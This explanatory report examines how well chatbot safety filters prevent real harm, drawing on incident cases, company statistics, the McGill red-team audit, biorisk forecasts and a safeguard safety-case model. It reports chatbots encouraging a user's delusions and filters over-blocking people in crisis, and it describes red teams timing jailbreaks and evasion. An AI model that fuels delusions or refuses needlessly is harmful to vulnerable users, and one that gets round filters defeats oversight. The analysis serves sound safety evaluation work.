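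A correct response can also come too late. Nolan describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with serious mental illness. Police shot him in April 2025 after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. ChatGPT's first replies that day seemed to encourage his delusions and anger, but then its safeguards took effect and it urged him to seek help. Auditors who checked only whether the system had caught the conversation would conclude that it had.

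### Conversations that ended safely

These cases are good evidence of where safeguards fail. They show that a ban without follow-up can leave a dangerous person free to return, and that a serious report can get lost in a support inbox. Because nobody investigates the deaths that safeguards prevent, the cases provide almost no evidence of how often safeguards work.

Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot in detail that they want to die, and 14 of them would die within a year if it had no safeguards (the numbers are invented). If safeguards save four of them, reporters and lawyers can find at most ten transcripts from people who died, and the safeguards failed in all of them. They can't identify the four survivors, because nobody knows those four would have died. If the safeguards were useless, they could find up to 14 such transcripts. A reader who sees only these transcripts, and doesn't know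 how many similar conversations ended safely, can't tell whether the safeguards saved anyone.

The public record also misses many failures. Rottenberg's conversations came to light only because a friend asked to see her laptop, and other families may never have looked. Published success stories are selective too. OpenAI's October 2026 post links to two news items as examples of referrals that made a difference, according to Bot Mutiny. Two good examples out of more than 200 referrals are as selective as four bad ones out of millions of conversations. Cases become more useful when researchers compare them with similar conversations that ended safely, as in a case-control study.

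### Incident databases and reporting laws

Two public collections bring together reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts reports from the public, mostly links to news articles, and its editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news coverage around the world. Both are useful for finding examples, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because an incident usually enters them only after a journalist has written about it.

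Press reports may miss most of the cases in which chatbots seriously harm people. Nolan cites researchers who had found at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. In the same month, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. These figures measure different things, since many of those people would have been ill with or without a chatbot. But the number of people chatbots have seriously harmed in this way could still be many times 17.

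Trends in these databases are also hard to interpret. Recorded incidents can increase because there is more harm, more people use chatbots, lawyers file more suits, or editors become more interested after an event like Tumbler Ridge. The count might therefore go up even if a developer introduced a better filter at the same time.

Mandatory reporting could reduce this dependence on the press by requiring companies to disclose incidents that journalists don't know about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report within 72 hours. But both laws are mainly about catastrophes, so the required reports could omit all the harms described in this section. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously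 injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge fall far below that threshold, as does a single suicide.

### How many people are in crisis

The most widely quoted figures on distressed users come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in any given week. NPR applies that share to a more recent total of 900 million users and gets 1.35 million people a week. Using the 800 million users OpenAI had at the time of the estimate gives 1.2 million.

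This is a count of what OpenAI's tools detect, so it includes people who would never have acted and leaves out anyone who hid their intentions. It is also hard to use as a baseline for judging later improvements. Georgetown Law (2025) notes that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates, and the company warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". Even with a constant method, the share could fall because people who found ChatGPT unhelpful had stopped confiding in it.

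OpenAI also said that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. When clinicians graded answers, the drop compared with an older model, GPT-4o, was smaller, at 39% to 52% according to Platformer. The clinicians disagreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in up to 29% of cases, so an increase in desirable answers is weak evidence that people in crisis are safer.

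Getting from answers to outcomes takes one more number:

**attempts prevented = people in crisis × fall in the share who get a bad answer × extra risk from a bad answer**

Suppose a million people a week are in crisis and the share who get a bad answer falls from 20% to 5%, a 75% reduction. Then 150,000 fewer people get a bad answer each week. If a bad answer raises the chance of a suicide attempt by one in 10,000, the improvement prevents 15 attempts a week, but if it raises the chance by one in a million, the improvement prevents about eight a year. OpenAI has published a relative change in the share of bad answers, but nobody has measured how much a bad answer changes the chance of an attempt. Some answers that the company counts as bad could even lower it, such as those that keep a lonely person talking when the standard calls for a referral.

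Reducing the number of answers that encourage despair is still a sensible goal, and it probably helps some people. But companies choose which improvements to announce. In a post that Santa Clara University quotes, Adler wrote that AI companies will be more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

### Police referrals and bans

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. This figure is closer to real-world outcomes than most, because it counts an action people took after the classifier had flagged a conversation. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The company also gave no breakdown by place or result.

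OpenAI's referral figure is consistent with almost any effect on violence. If one in 100 of the people referred would otherwise have attacked someone, and the police stopped half of those attacks, the referrals prevented one attack in three months. If only one in 10,000 would have, the referrals would prevent one attack every 25 years at that rate. The figure will also change whenever OpenAI changes its criteria. OpenAI loosened them after the June 2025 ban, so an increase since then would not show that users had become more dangerous or that the company had become better at finding dangerous ones.

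Referrals to police can also do harm. A reviewer's mistake could send police to the home of a novelist or a frightened teenager, just as the false report in the Kiwi Farms case sent them to an activist's home. An honest account of 200 referrals would include how many led police to a person who posed no threat.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, in the first half of 2026 the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation and received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. The reports could lead to children being found and abusers arrested, but the page doesn't give the number that did, which the clearing house or the police might know.

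Company threat reports, which describe groups that misused a model and lost their accounts, contain more information about consequences. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concludes that the campaign, which was built around a fake research institute, seems to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI rates influence operations by how far they spread. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI placed another Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

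These assessments come closer to measuring outcomes than any accuracy figure does, but they only describe what an operation achieved while it still had its accounts. They don't show what it would have achieved without the ban, or what its operators did next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such groups combine AI with websites and social media accounts, rarely limit themselves to one platform, and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A ban by one company therefore removes only one of their tools, and the substitution rate is probably high.

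### Tests by outsiders

Researchers outside the companies can avoid selective publication by testing the chatbots themselves. The most informative of these tests for judging filters is McGill University's *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), which used 420 conversations in English and French to try to draw harmful content out of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The conversations covered six of the seven kinds of harm listed in a Canadian online safety bill. In 145 of them (35%), the chatbot produced the harmful content in full.

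The average hides very large differences, so nobody should quote 35% as the failure rate of chatbots in general:

| Product | Through the developer interface | Through the public app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude (Haiku model) | 2% | Not reported as a figure in the summary |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

Steel and colleagues tested two versions of most products because the public app can carry filters that the developer interface lacks. In principle, comparing the two shows what the extra safeguards add. Gemini's app did essentially no better than its developer interface. ChatGPT's app did much better, but it was running a different model, usually a smaller one, so the audit doesn't show that a filter caused the improvement.

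Meta AI's resistance was the most clearly attributable to a filter. A classifier blocked requests before the model could answer, and only 5% of attempts succeeded. But Meta offered no developer interface at the time, so there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. The audit therefore shows that a product with a strict filter can be very resistant, and that Claude was about as resistant mostly because of the model itself. Claude's 2% is one success in 60 attempts, so the difference from Meta AI's 5% could easily be chance.

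Steel and colleagues did not measure over-blocking. They defend this by arguing that a product that refuses too much loses users to its rivals, so the market corrects excessive caution but not excessive permissiveness. That argument is convincing for someone who wants help with homework or code, but much less so for a person in crisis. If a suicidal user stops typing after a flat refusal, the company sees only an ended session and has no more reason to find out what happened than it would after a harmful answer. Meta AI's filter cut off conversations about self-harm outright, which the audit counts as a success but which might not have helped a real user.

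Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that research shared with *TIME* in October 2026 found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help. If that is typical, better classifiers would do little for these users, and developers should improve how chatbots respond. An investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also tested how chatbots respond to dangerous requests.

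In all these tests, the people or programs typing the messages had no intention of hurting anyone, so the success rates don't show how often real users get harmful content, let alone what they do with it. Persistent testers who know many ways to rephrase a request will succeed more often than most people would, but someone who talks to a chatbot for months may weaken its safeguards in ways that a short test would miss.

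### How far each figure reaches

| Figure | What it measures | Furthest point it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | Conversations that OpenAI's tools identify | Detection |
| Over 99% of uses of one jailbreak blocked on Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Performance against a known technique in testing | Response |
| 65% to 80% fewer undesired answers (OpenAI) | Answers that fall short of the company's standards | Response |
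| 39% to 52% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Clinicians' ratings of answers | Response |
| 35% of 420 attempts succeeded (Steel and colleagues) | Harmful content that testers obtained | Response |
| Chatbots spot distress but often fail to refer (Nix) | Answers to test messages | Response |
| Over 200 police referrals in a quarter (OpenAI) | Cases that OpenAI passed on | Follow-up |
| 126,597 child-safety reports in six months (OpenAI) | Reports that OpenAI sent | Follow-up |
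| Small audiences for a Russian campaign (OpenAI) | How far an operation spread before the ban | An outcome, with no counterfactual |

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a measure of its filters' effect on real-world outcomes or an estimate of how much harm they prevented. One reason is that companies do not normally learn what their users do offline, and finding out would mean linking private conversations to medical or police records. Companies facing lawsuits over deaths also have little incentive to count such deaths.

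OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It says the report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to risks, and will include anonymised examples and relevant data. Counts of flags, bans and referrals would add to the table but wouldn't show what happened afterwards. Even a little information about results would be more useful, such as how many of the 200 referrals led police to someone with a weapon or a plan, how many led to someone harmless, and how many people whom OpenAI banned for violence were back on a new account within a month.

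## Expert forecasts and risk models of what safeguards achieve

No one is known to have caused an epidemic with a chatbot's help, so incident records can't show whether filters have made one less likely. Developers and governments still have to decide how much protection to demand, so they use expert forecasts, or models that split the risk into parts that are easier to estimate. Both depend on human judgement, and researchers had a rare chance to check some of that judgement against the result of the Active Site trial.

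### What the experts forecast

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. The experts then gave new forecasts for thirteen scenarios of AI capability. In the scenario where models matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, the median rose to 1.5%. Another 22 people with outstanding forecasting records gave similar answers.

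In another scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% with certain protections in place. By these estimates, the protections would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths.

It would be easy to quote that as the effect of filters, but the experts were judging a package. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary from the organisation that ran the survey, describes three measures:

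- a requirement that the most advanced models have closed weights, so that nobody can download them
- safeguards against jailbreaks on those models
- a legal requirement in major economies that companies selling made-to-order DNA and similar molecules screen their customers and orders

The headline figure covers model safeguards, closed weights and screening together, so it doesn't show how much of the fall the experts would credit to the safeguards. There may be no single answer, because the effect of each measure depends on the others. If safeguards and closed weights alone would bring the risk down to 0.7%, and screening alone to 0.6% (both figures are invented), then the two AI measures lower the risk by 0.55 percentage points without screening, but by only 0.2 if screening is already in place.

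The first measure matters most for interpreting the result. If nobody can download a leading model, a blocked person has far fewer places to go. The 0.4% figure therefore assumes much less substitution than there is in December 2026, when anyone can download Kimi K3. It also assumes that the rules bind every leading developer. An expert asked about one company's filter, with open-weight models a few months behind, would presumably have given a figure closer to 1.25%.

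### Checking the forecasters

Most participants thought models would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

The experts might have given a forecast lower than 1.5% for 2028 had they known how soon a model would meet the condition, so that figure may be too high now. Someone who thinks a test is very hard will take a pass as a sign of very advanced AI and raise the forecast. If the test turns out to be easier than it looked, a pass is weaker evidence that AI is so advanced.

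They had a second test in the Active Site trial. Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers:

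| | Internet only | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about this kind of work, gave the least accurate forecasts, though the groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant.

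The forecasters were clearly wrong about the success rate itself, but they may have been right about AI's effect on it. The median forecaster expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies within the trial's confidence interval.

Experts in the first survey underestimated how well the models would do on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how well beginners using the models would do in a laboratory. Readers could adjust for the error if it always went in one direction, but the direction seems to depend on the question, and nobody knows whether experts overestimate or underestimate in their forecasts about epidemics.

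Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result. They estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would lead to at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The change is in a sensible direction, but it is tiny compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so the narrowing may not mean the forecasts became more accurate. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best were similar to the rest, with a median that fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

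The forecasters' answers to a hypothetical question are more useful for assessing filters. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median outbreak forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If all of the risk came from novices with chatbots, making them five times as successful should make the forecast about five times as high. It slightly more than doubled, as one would expect if novices accounted for about a third of the original 0.3%. The rest would come from the other sources the question covered, which were states, trained scientists and laboratory accidents, and a filter aimed at novices cannot prevent an accident in a government laboratory.

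Forecasters also expected that only 7% of people with access to models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Forecasters who learned only the final score in 2025 could not have known this.

These surveys are reasonable evidence that informed people expect safeguards to reduce harm, especially when combined with controls on materials. But they don't reliably measure the size of that reduction, so a developer should not report the difference between two median forecasts as lives saved.

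### Safeguards as lost time

With a risk model, readers can at least see how the estimate was reached. The most detailed public one for safeguards is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues. It models safeguards by how much of an attacker's time they take up. Someone with a limited number of weeks who spends some of them getting past a filter has fewer left for the attack itself.

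The model concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts lasting more than two weeks. It needs three kinds of information:

- The **time-cost curve** gives a person's chance of success for each amount of time they put in. There is one curve for people without the AI assistant and another for people using it with no safeguards.
- The **willingness to pay** is the spread of how long different people would keep trying.
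- The **evasion cost** is the extra time it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards.

Experts have to estimate the first two, with help from tests of what the model can do. A developer can measure the third by giving a red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) a list of harmful requests and recording how long they take to get each one answered. Graders score the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's. The developer doesn't ban members of the red team, because that would interrupt the test. Instead, whenever the system would have banned one, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team works out.

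The added risk from the assistant, U, is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

**U = R(post) − R(none)**

**R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt**

**R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt**

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from each success, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend time t. The integral is the average chance of success across people willing to spend different amounts of time. The paper's line for R(none) contains p_pre, the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This is evidently a misprint for p_none, which the paper defines as the success curve with no assistant. With p_pre there, any safeguard that slowed people down would make U negative, as if releasing the assistant had made the world safer.

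The last equation turns evasion cost into lost success:

**p_post(n/Q + E(n)) = p_pre(n/Q)**

Without safeguards, a person who makes Q requests a week needs n/Q weeks to make n requests. With safeguards, the same requests take an extra E(n) weeks, so the person reaches the same chance of success E(n) weeks later.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, half of the people who attempt an attack are willing to spend four weeks on it, and the other half are willing to spend twelve. Getting past the safeguards takes four weeks, regardless of how many requests follow.

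| | Chance of success, 4-week people | Chance of success, 12-week people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2.5% | 1.25% |

The impatient people spend all their time trying to get past the safeguards and get no help from the assistant. The patient ones have eight weeks left, and eight weeks with an unprotected assistant would give them a 2.5% chance of success. The assistant adds 2 percentage points of risk without safeguards and 0.75 with them, so the safeguards remove 62.5% of the added risk. With 100 attempts a year, that means 1.25 fewer successes a year.

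The formula for incidents averted treats each person as either caught or not, so a filter that everyone eventually defeats has a recall of zero per person. In this model, such a filter still prevents more than half of the harm that the assistant would have added. The safeguards remove all of the help the assistant gave impatient people, but only half of the help it gave patient ones.

### Testing the assumptions

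Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, acknowledge that some are false, and call the result a "toy model". The most important assumption is that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which leaves out people who react to a refusal in some other way. If a fifth of the patient group gave up at the first refusal, the average chance of success would fall to 1%, and the safeguards would remove 75% of the added risk. If everyone instead made up the lost time by trying for four weeks longer, the safeguards would remove none of it. A refusal might discourage some people and make others more determined, and no study of would-be attackers shows which reaction is more common.

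Time is also a poor measure of the effect of reporting a user to the police, because an arrest would end the attempt, not just delay it. The safeguards in the paper include reporting the worst cases, but the model counts a ban only as a delay.

Another assumption is that people make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, however long that takes. If safeguards were so strong that getting past them took ten weeks, the patient people in the example would have two weeks left. Their chance of success would be about 0.5%, assuming it rises steadily over the first four weeks, which is lower than the 1% they would have had with no AI at all. The model's estimate of attacks prevented by safeguards would then include attacks that had nothing to do with AI. Some people might waste months on a chatbot, but most would eventually give up on it and use the internet.

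They might also use another chatbot. If, in the example, an equally capable model with no safeguards took a week to find and set up, everyone would lose one week instead of four. The average chance of success would then be about 2.2%, and the safeguards would remove only about 16% of the added risk. The red team's measurement would be the same, so a developer can estimate very carefully how long its own safeguards take to evade and still be badly wrong about the harm they prevent.

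The model also keeps the number of attempts fixed. AI might instead make an attack look more achievable, so that more people try. If attempts doubled from 100 to 200 a year once a capable assistant was on the market, with or without safeguards, the results would be:

| | Attempts stay at 100 | Attempts double to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, no assistant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Successes, no safeguards | 2.5 | 5 |
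| Successes, with safeguards | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Prevented by safeguards | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Still added by the assistant | 0.75 | 2 |

Compared with the fixed risk model's estimates, the safeguards prevent twice as many successes, but the assistant still adds nearly three times as much risk. A developer relying on the fixed model could get a reassuring answer about whether to release an AI model while underestimating how many successes its filter prevents.

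The assumption that attempts are independent fails when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because evasion then becomes easier for everyone at once. In one of the paper's simulations of this case, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level because attacks take time to prepare, and the developer responds within one month. That reasoning works for slow projects, but the paper concedes that the case is much harder to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

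Clymer and colleagues defend their assumptions by arguing that a developer can choose cautious values. For example, they want the red team to be more skilled than real novices so that the evaluation doesn't overstate the protection. Cautious estimates of remaining risk are sensible for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but they underestimate how much harm a filter prevents. If the red team needs four weeks and a real novice would need eight, the safeguards in the example remove all of the added risk, not 62.5%.

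### From skills to epidemics

Clymer and colleagues leave the number of attempts and the chances of success for others to fill in. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to estimate them for one threat, an epidemic started by a "lone wolf", meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. His model multiplies six factors:

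**expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

Operational success means overcoming practical challenges, such as avoiding the police. An epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. In Righetti's main scenario, AI crosses two thresholds. It raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. The arrows show which inputs he changes.

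| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20%. Multiplying these best guesses gives an annual risk of about 0.16% before the change and 1.1% after it, close to the medians of 0.15% and 1.05% from his simulations. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates assume no added safeguards, so a perfect filter could lower the annual risk by at most the difference of 0.9 percentage points by withholding help, and only if nobody could get that help elsewhere. The Active Site trial did not find a gain close to ten points for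 the models of mid-2025, although its tasks were different.

At baseline, most of the risk comes from the PhDs, who are few but far more capable. In the AI scenario, about 60% comes from the science and engineering graduates. This supports the usual focus on novices only if AI gives them such a large boost.

Attempt rates matter almost as much as skill. Righetti doubles them for everyone except the PhDs, because people who think they will succeed are more likely to try. With the original rates, the risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7%. Nearly half of the added risk therefore comes from an assumption about motivation, which the uplift model leaves out by keeping attempts fixed. Some reviewers of his estimates declined to raise the rates, and one called doing so too speculative. The assumption is plausible, though, and would make a filter more valuable as a deterrent.

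Righetti's estimates have very wide ranges. The 90% interval for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 12.75% a year, and its lower end equals the median without AI. The weakest input is the attempt rate, which for science and engineering graduates without AI could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.3 per million. Righetti based it on the few known biological plots and on comparisons with events such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. Some experts in the 2025 survey gave far higher rates, which he judged unreasonable and mostly set aside.

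The medians resemble the survey's, where the risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. But Righetti helped write that survey and used its answers for several of his inputs, and his model defines an epidemic differently. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read his draft first, and he acknowledges that this could have anchored their answers. So the agreement shows that a fairly small community of researchers finds these numbers believable, which is much weaker evidence than several teams reaching them independently.

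Newer methods also depend on expert judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts to translate test scores into risk, arguing that the links between the two are too complex to calculate directly. It also uses a simulated panel of language models acting as experts. The simulated panel is quick and cheap to run, but models that have learned from the published estimates may simply repeat them.

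To estimate attackers' chances of success in the laboratory, Righetti estimated how long they would keep trying, which directly affects how much a delay reduces risk. He used past terrorist plots and the survey, with studies of dieting and gym membership as a rough check. Among people who put in at least one month, he thinks about a third would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year, so the number still trying roughly halves each time the duration doubles.

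The uplift model depends on how long people are willing to work on a project. If a filter adds a month to a three-month project, the share of people who keep working to the end falls from about a third to a quarter, so the filter stops one in four of those who would have finished. If it adds a month to a twelve-month project, the share falls from about 8.3% to 7.7%, and the filter stops only one in thirteen. The survey's median answers imply that 63% of the science and engineering graduates who could succeed without better AI would put in at least a year. A month's delay would hardly affect them. The delay would matter much more if AI cut the work to three months, because the people newly able to succeed would be the least patient.

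## Why effects on rare harms are hard to detect

Forecasters and risk modellers estimate the effect of safeguards because nobody has measured it directly. Measuring it would mean giving some users a filter, leaving others without one, and comparing how many in each group come to harm. When the harm is rare, this comparison can easily miss a real benefit or show one that does not exist.

### How many people a trial needs

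Suicide is a good test case because countries record it fairly consistently. According to CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury*, a statistical page from the US public health agency, 48,824 people in the United States died by suicide in 2024, or 14.4 per 100,000. KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, from a health research organisation, gives an age-adjusted rate of 13.7. Suppose the rate among a chatbot's users is 14, and a developer wants to know whether a filter lowers it by 10%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

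**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is the share of people who die within a year without the filter (0.00014), and p₂ is the share who die with it (0.000126). The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the reduction if it is real. The trial would need to follow about 10.65 million people per group, or 21.3 million in total, for a year.

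The number is so large because chance strongly affects small counts. A comparison group of 10.65 million would have about 1,490 suicides and the filtered group about 1,340. Chance alone could move that gap of about 150 by about 100 in either direction.

A trial's power therefore depends on the number of deaths more than the number of people. In a group with a higher risk, fewer people are needed to reach the same number of deaths:

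| Reduction to detect | Deaths in the comparison group | People per group at 14 per 100,000 | People per group at 200 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 10.65 million | 745,000 |
| 25% | 220 | 1.57 million | 110,000 |
| 50% | 47 | 336,000 | 23,500 |

The assumed rate of 200 is reasonable for people who have told someone they are suicidal. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial of two online support programmes for US outpatients who had frequent suicidal thoughts. Of the 18,644 people in the analysis, 45 died by suicide over 18 months, or roughly 160 per 100,000 a year.

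That trial was very large for the field, but it had less than 2% of the roughly 2,800 deaths, across both groups, needed to detect a 10% reduction. Other trials have had far fewer deaths. *Impact of sources of strength on adolescent suicide deaths*, by Wyman, Cero and colleagues, pooled three trials of a prevention programme in 78 American high schools. There were no suicides in the schools that had the programme and four in those still waiting for it. If the programme had no effect and the two groups of students were the same size, all four deaths would fall in the waiting group one time in sixteen. A review called *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* found only one study that reported the number of deaths, which was zero.

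Studies that measure deaths may need to cover a whole region. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* estimates that the trial needed at least 184 suicides a year to detect a 20% fall. The researchers could expect that many only because the trial covered an entire province, which had 365 suicides in 2017. In the United States, the Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Suicide* (2002) proposed a network of five to ten research centres, each covering about 100,000 people. Even ten centres would have covered less than a tenth of the people needed for one group in the first row of the table.

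### Enough users, but no link to outcomes

The largest chatbots have more than enough users. ChatGPT has about 900 million a week. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States, which would be about 160 million people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users overall show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the same share applies in the United States, that is more than 240,000 people. Many would be the same people from week to week, but over a year OpenAI might well see enough different people for a trial in a higher-risk group.

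A chatbot company has no way to find out which of its users died. The outpatient trial could do this because it took place in four health systems that already held patients' medical records, and the researchers added deaths from state data. A chatbot company may know only a user's email address, and some people have several accounts while others share one. Users also may not have agreed to have their accounts matched to medical or death records.

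If a developer can match only half of the deaths to users, and misses them equally in both groups, the trial needs twice as many people. If the filter changes who can be matched, for example because blocked users delete their accounts, the comparison is biased and adding people will not fix it.

### Events that have never happened

For some harms, the count so far is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication they had never seen could still happen. If none of n patients has had it, the true risk could be as high as 3/n. This rule of three also applies when n is a number of years instead of patients.

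If events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ that would give a 5% chance of seeing none. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/T. After three years without an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, the true rate could still be as high as one a year.

Suppose a developer records no attacks in the three years before it introduces a filter and none in the three years after. That record is consistent with the filter having cut the rate from nearly one attack a year to zero, had no effect, or increased the rate. If the true rate were one attack every ten years, there would be a 74% chance of three years without an attack. If the filter halved that rate, the chance would rise to 86%, so three years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the filter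 worked.

Waiting for enough data is impractical for the human-caused epidemics discussed earlier. The experts' median forecast was 0.3% a year, and it would take 1,000 years without such an epidemic to bring the upper limit on the annual risk down to that figure.

The upper limit is also a poor number to use in a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it to be cautious can backfire, and recommends stating what is already known and how uncertain it is. A developer that entered "one catastrophe a year" into a cost-benefit calculation could justify almost any amount of over-blocking. If the developer started instead from the experts' estimate of 0.3%, with an exponential distribution for the uncertainty, three years without a catastrophe would lower the estimate only to 0.297%.

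### Most users never trigger the filter

A filter can directly affect only the people it blocks, who are a small share of users, so averaging over all users dilutes the effect.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 14 per 100,000 die by suicide each year, for a total of 14,000 deaths. Suppose also that 700,000 of the users would trigger the filter at some point, and that without it 200 per 100,000 of this group would die by suicide, or 1,400 people. If the filter prevents a tenth of those deaths, it saves 140 lives but reduces total deaths by only 1%. Detecting a 1% reduction takes about 1.1 billion people per group, which is more users than any chatbot has.

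If researchers compare only the people who trigger the filter, the required sample returns to 745,000 per group. They also need to run the classifier on the unfiltered group, without blocking anything, to know whom to include from it. Finding that many people would mean screening about 106 million users per group.

Some dilution remains even then, because many people who trigger a filter are novelists, nurses or students who were never at risk, and others see the block and close the window. In the outpatient trial, only 31% of the people offered care management and 39% of those offered skills training actively took part. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the trial's protocol, specified 6,500 people per group in order to detect a 25% reduction in risk. If a programme cut risk by 25% among participants and did nothing for the rest, the reduction across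 the whole group would be only 8% to 10%, assuming that participants had average risk. Detecting that would have taken roughly seven to eleven times as many people.

### When the comparison group changes too

In a trial, researchers assume that the treatment given to one group doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Chatbot users talk to each other, so a blocked person can ask a friend with an unfiltered account or post a workaround that thousands of people read. News of a strict filter can also deter people in the unfiltered group, since nobody knows which group they are in.

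Here is an invented example with 10,000 people at risk in each group:

| | Attempts in the filtered group | Attempts in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| No filter for anyone | 40 | 40 |
| Filter for everyone | 30 | 30 |
| Trial, filter for one group | 32 | 36 |

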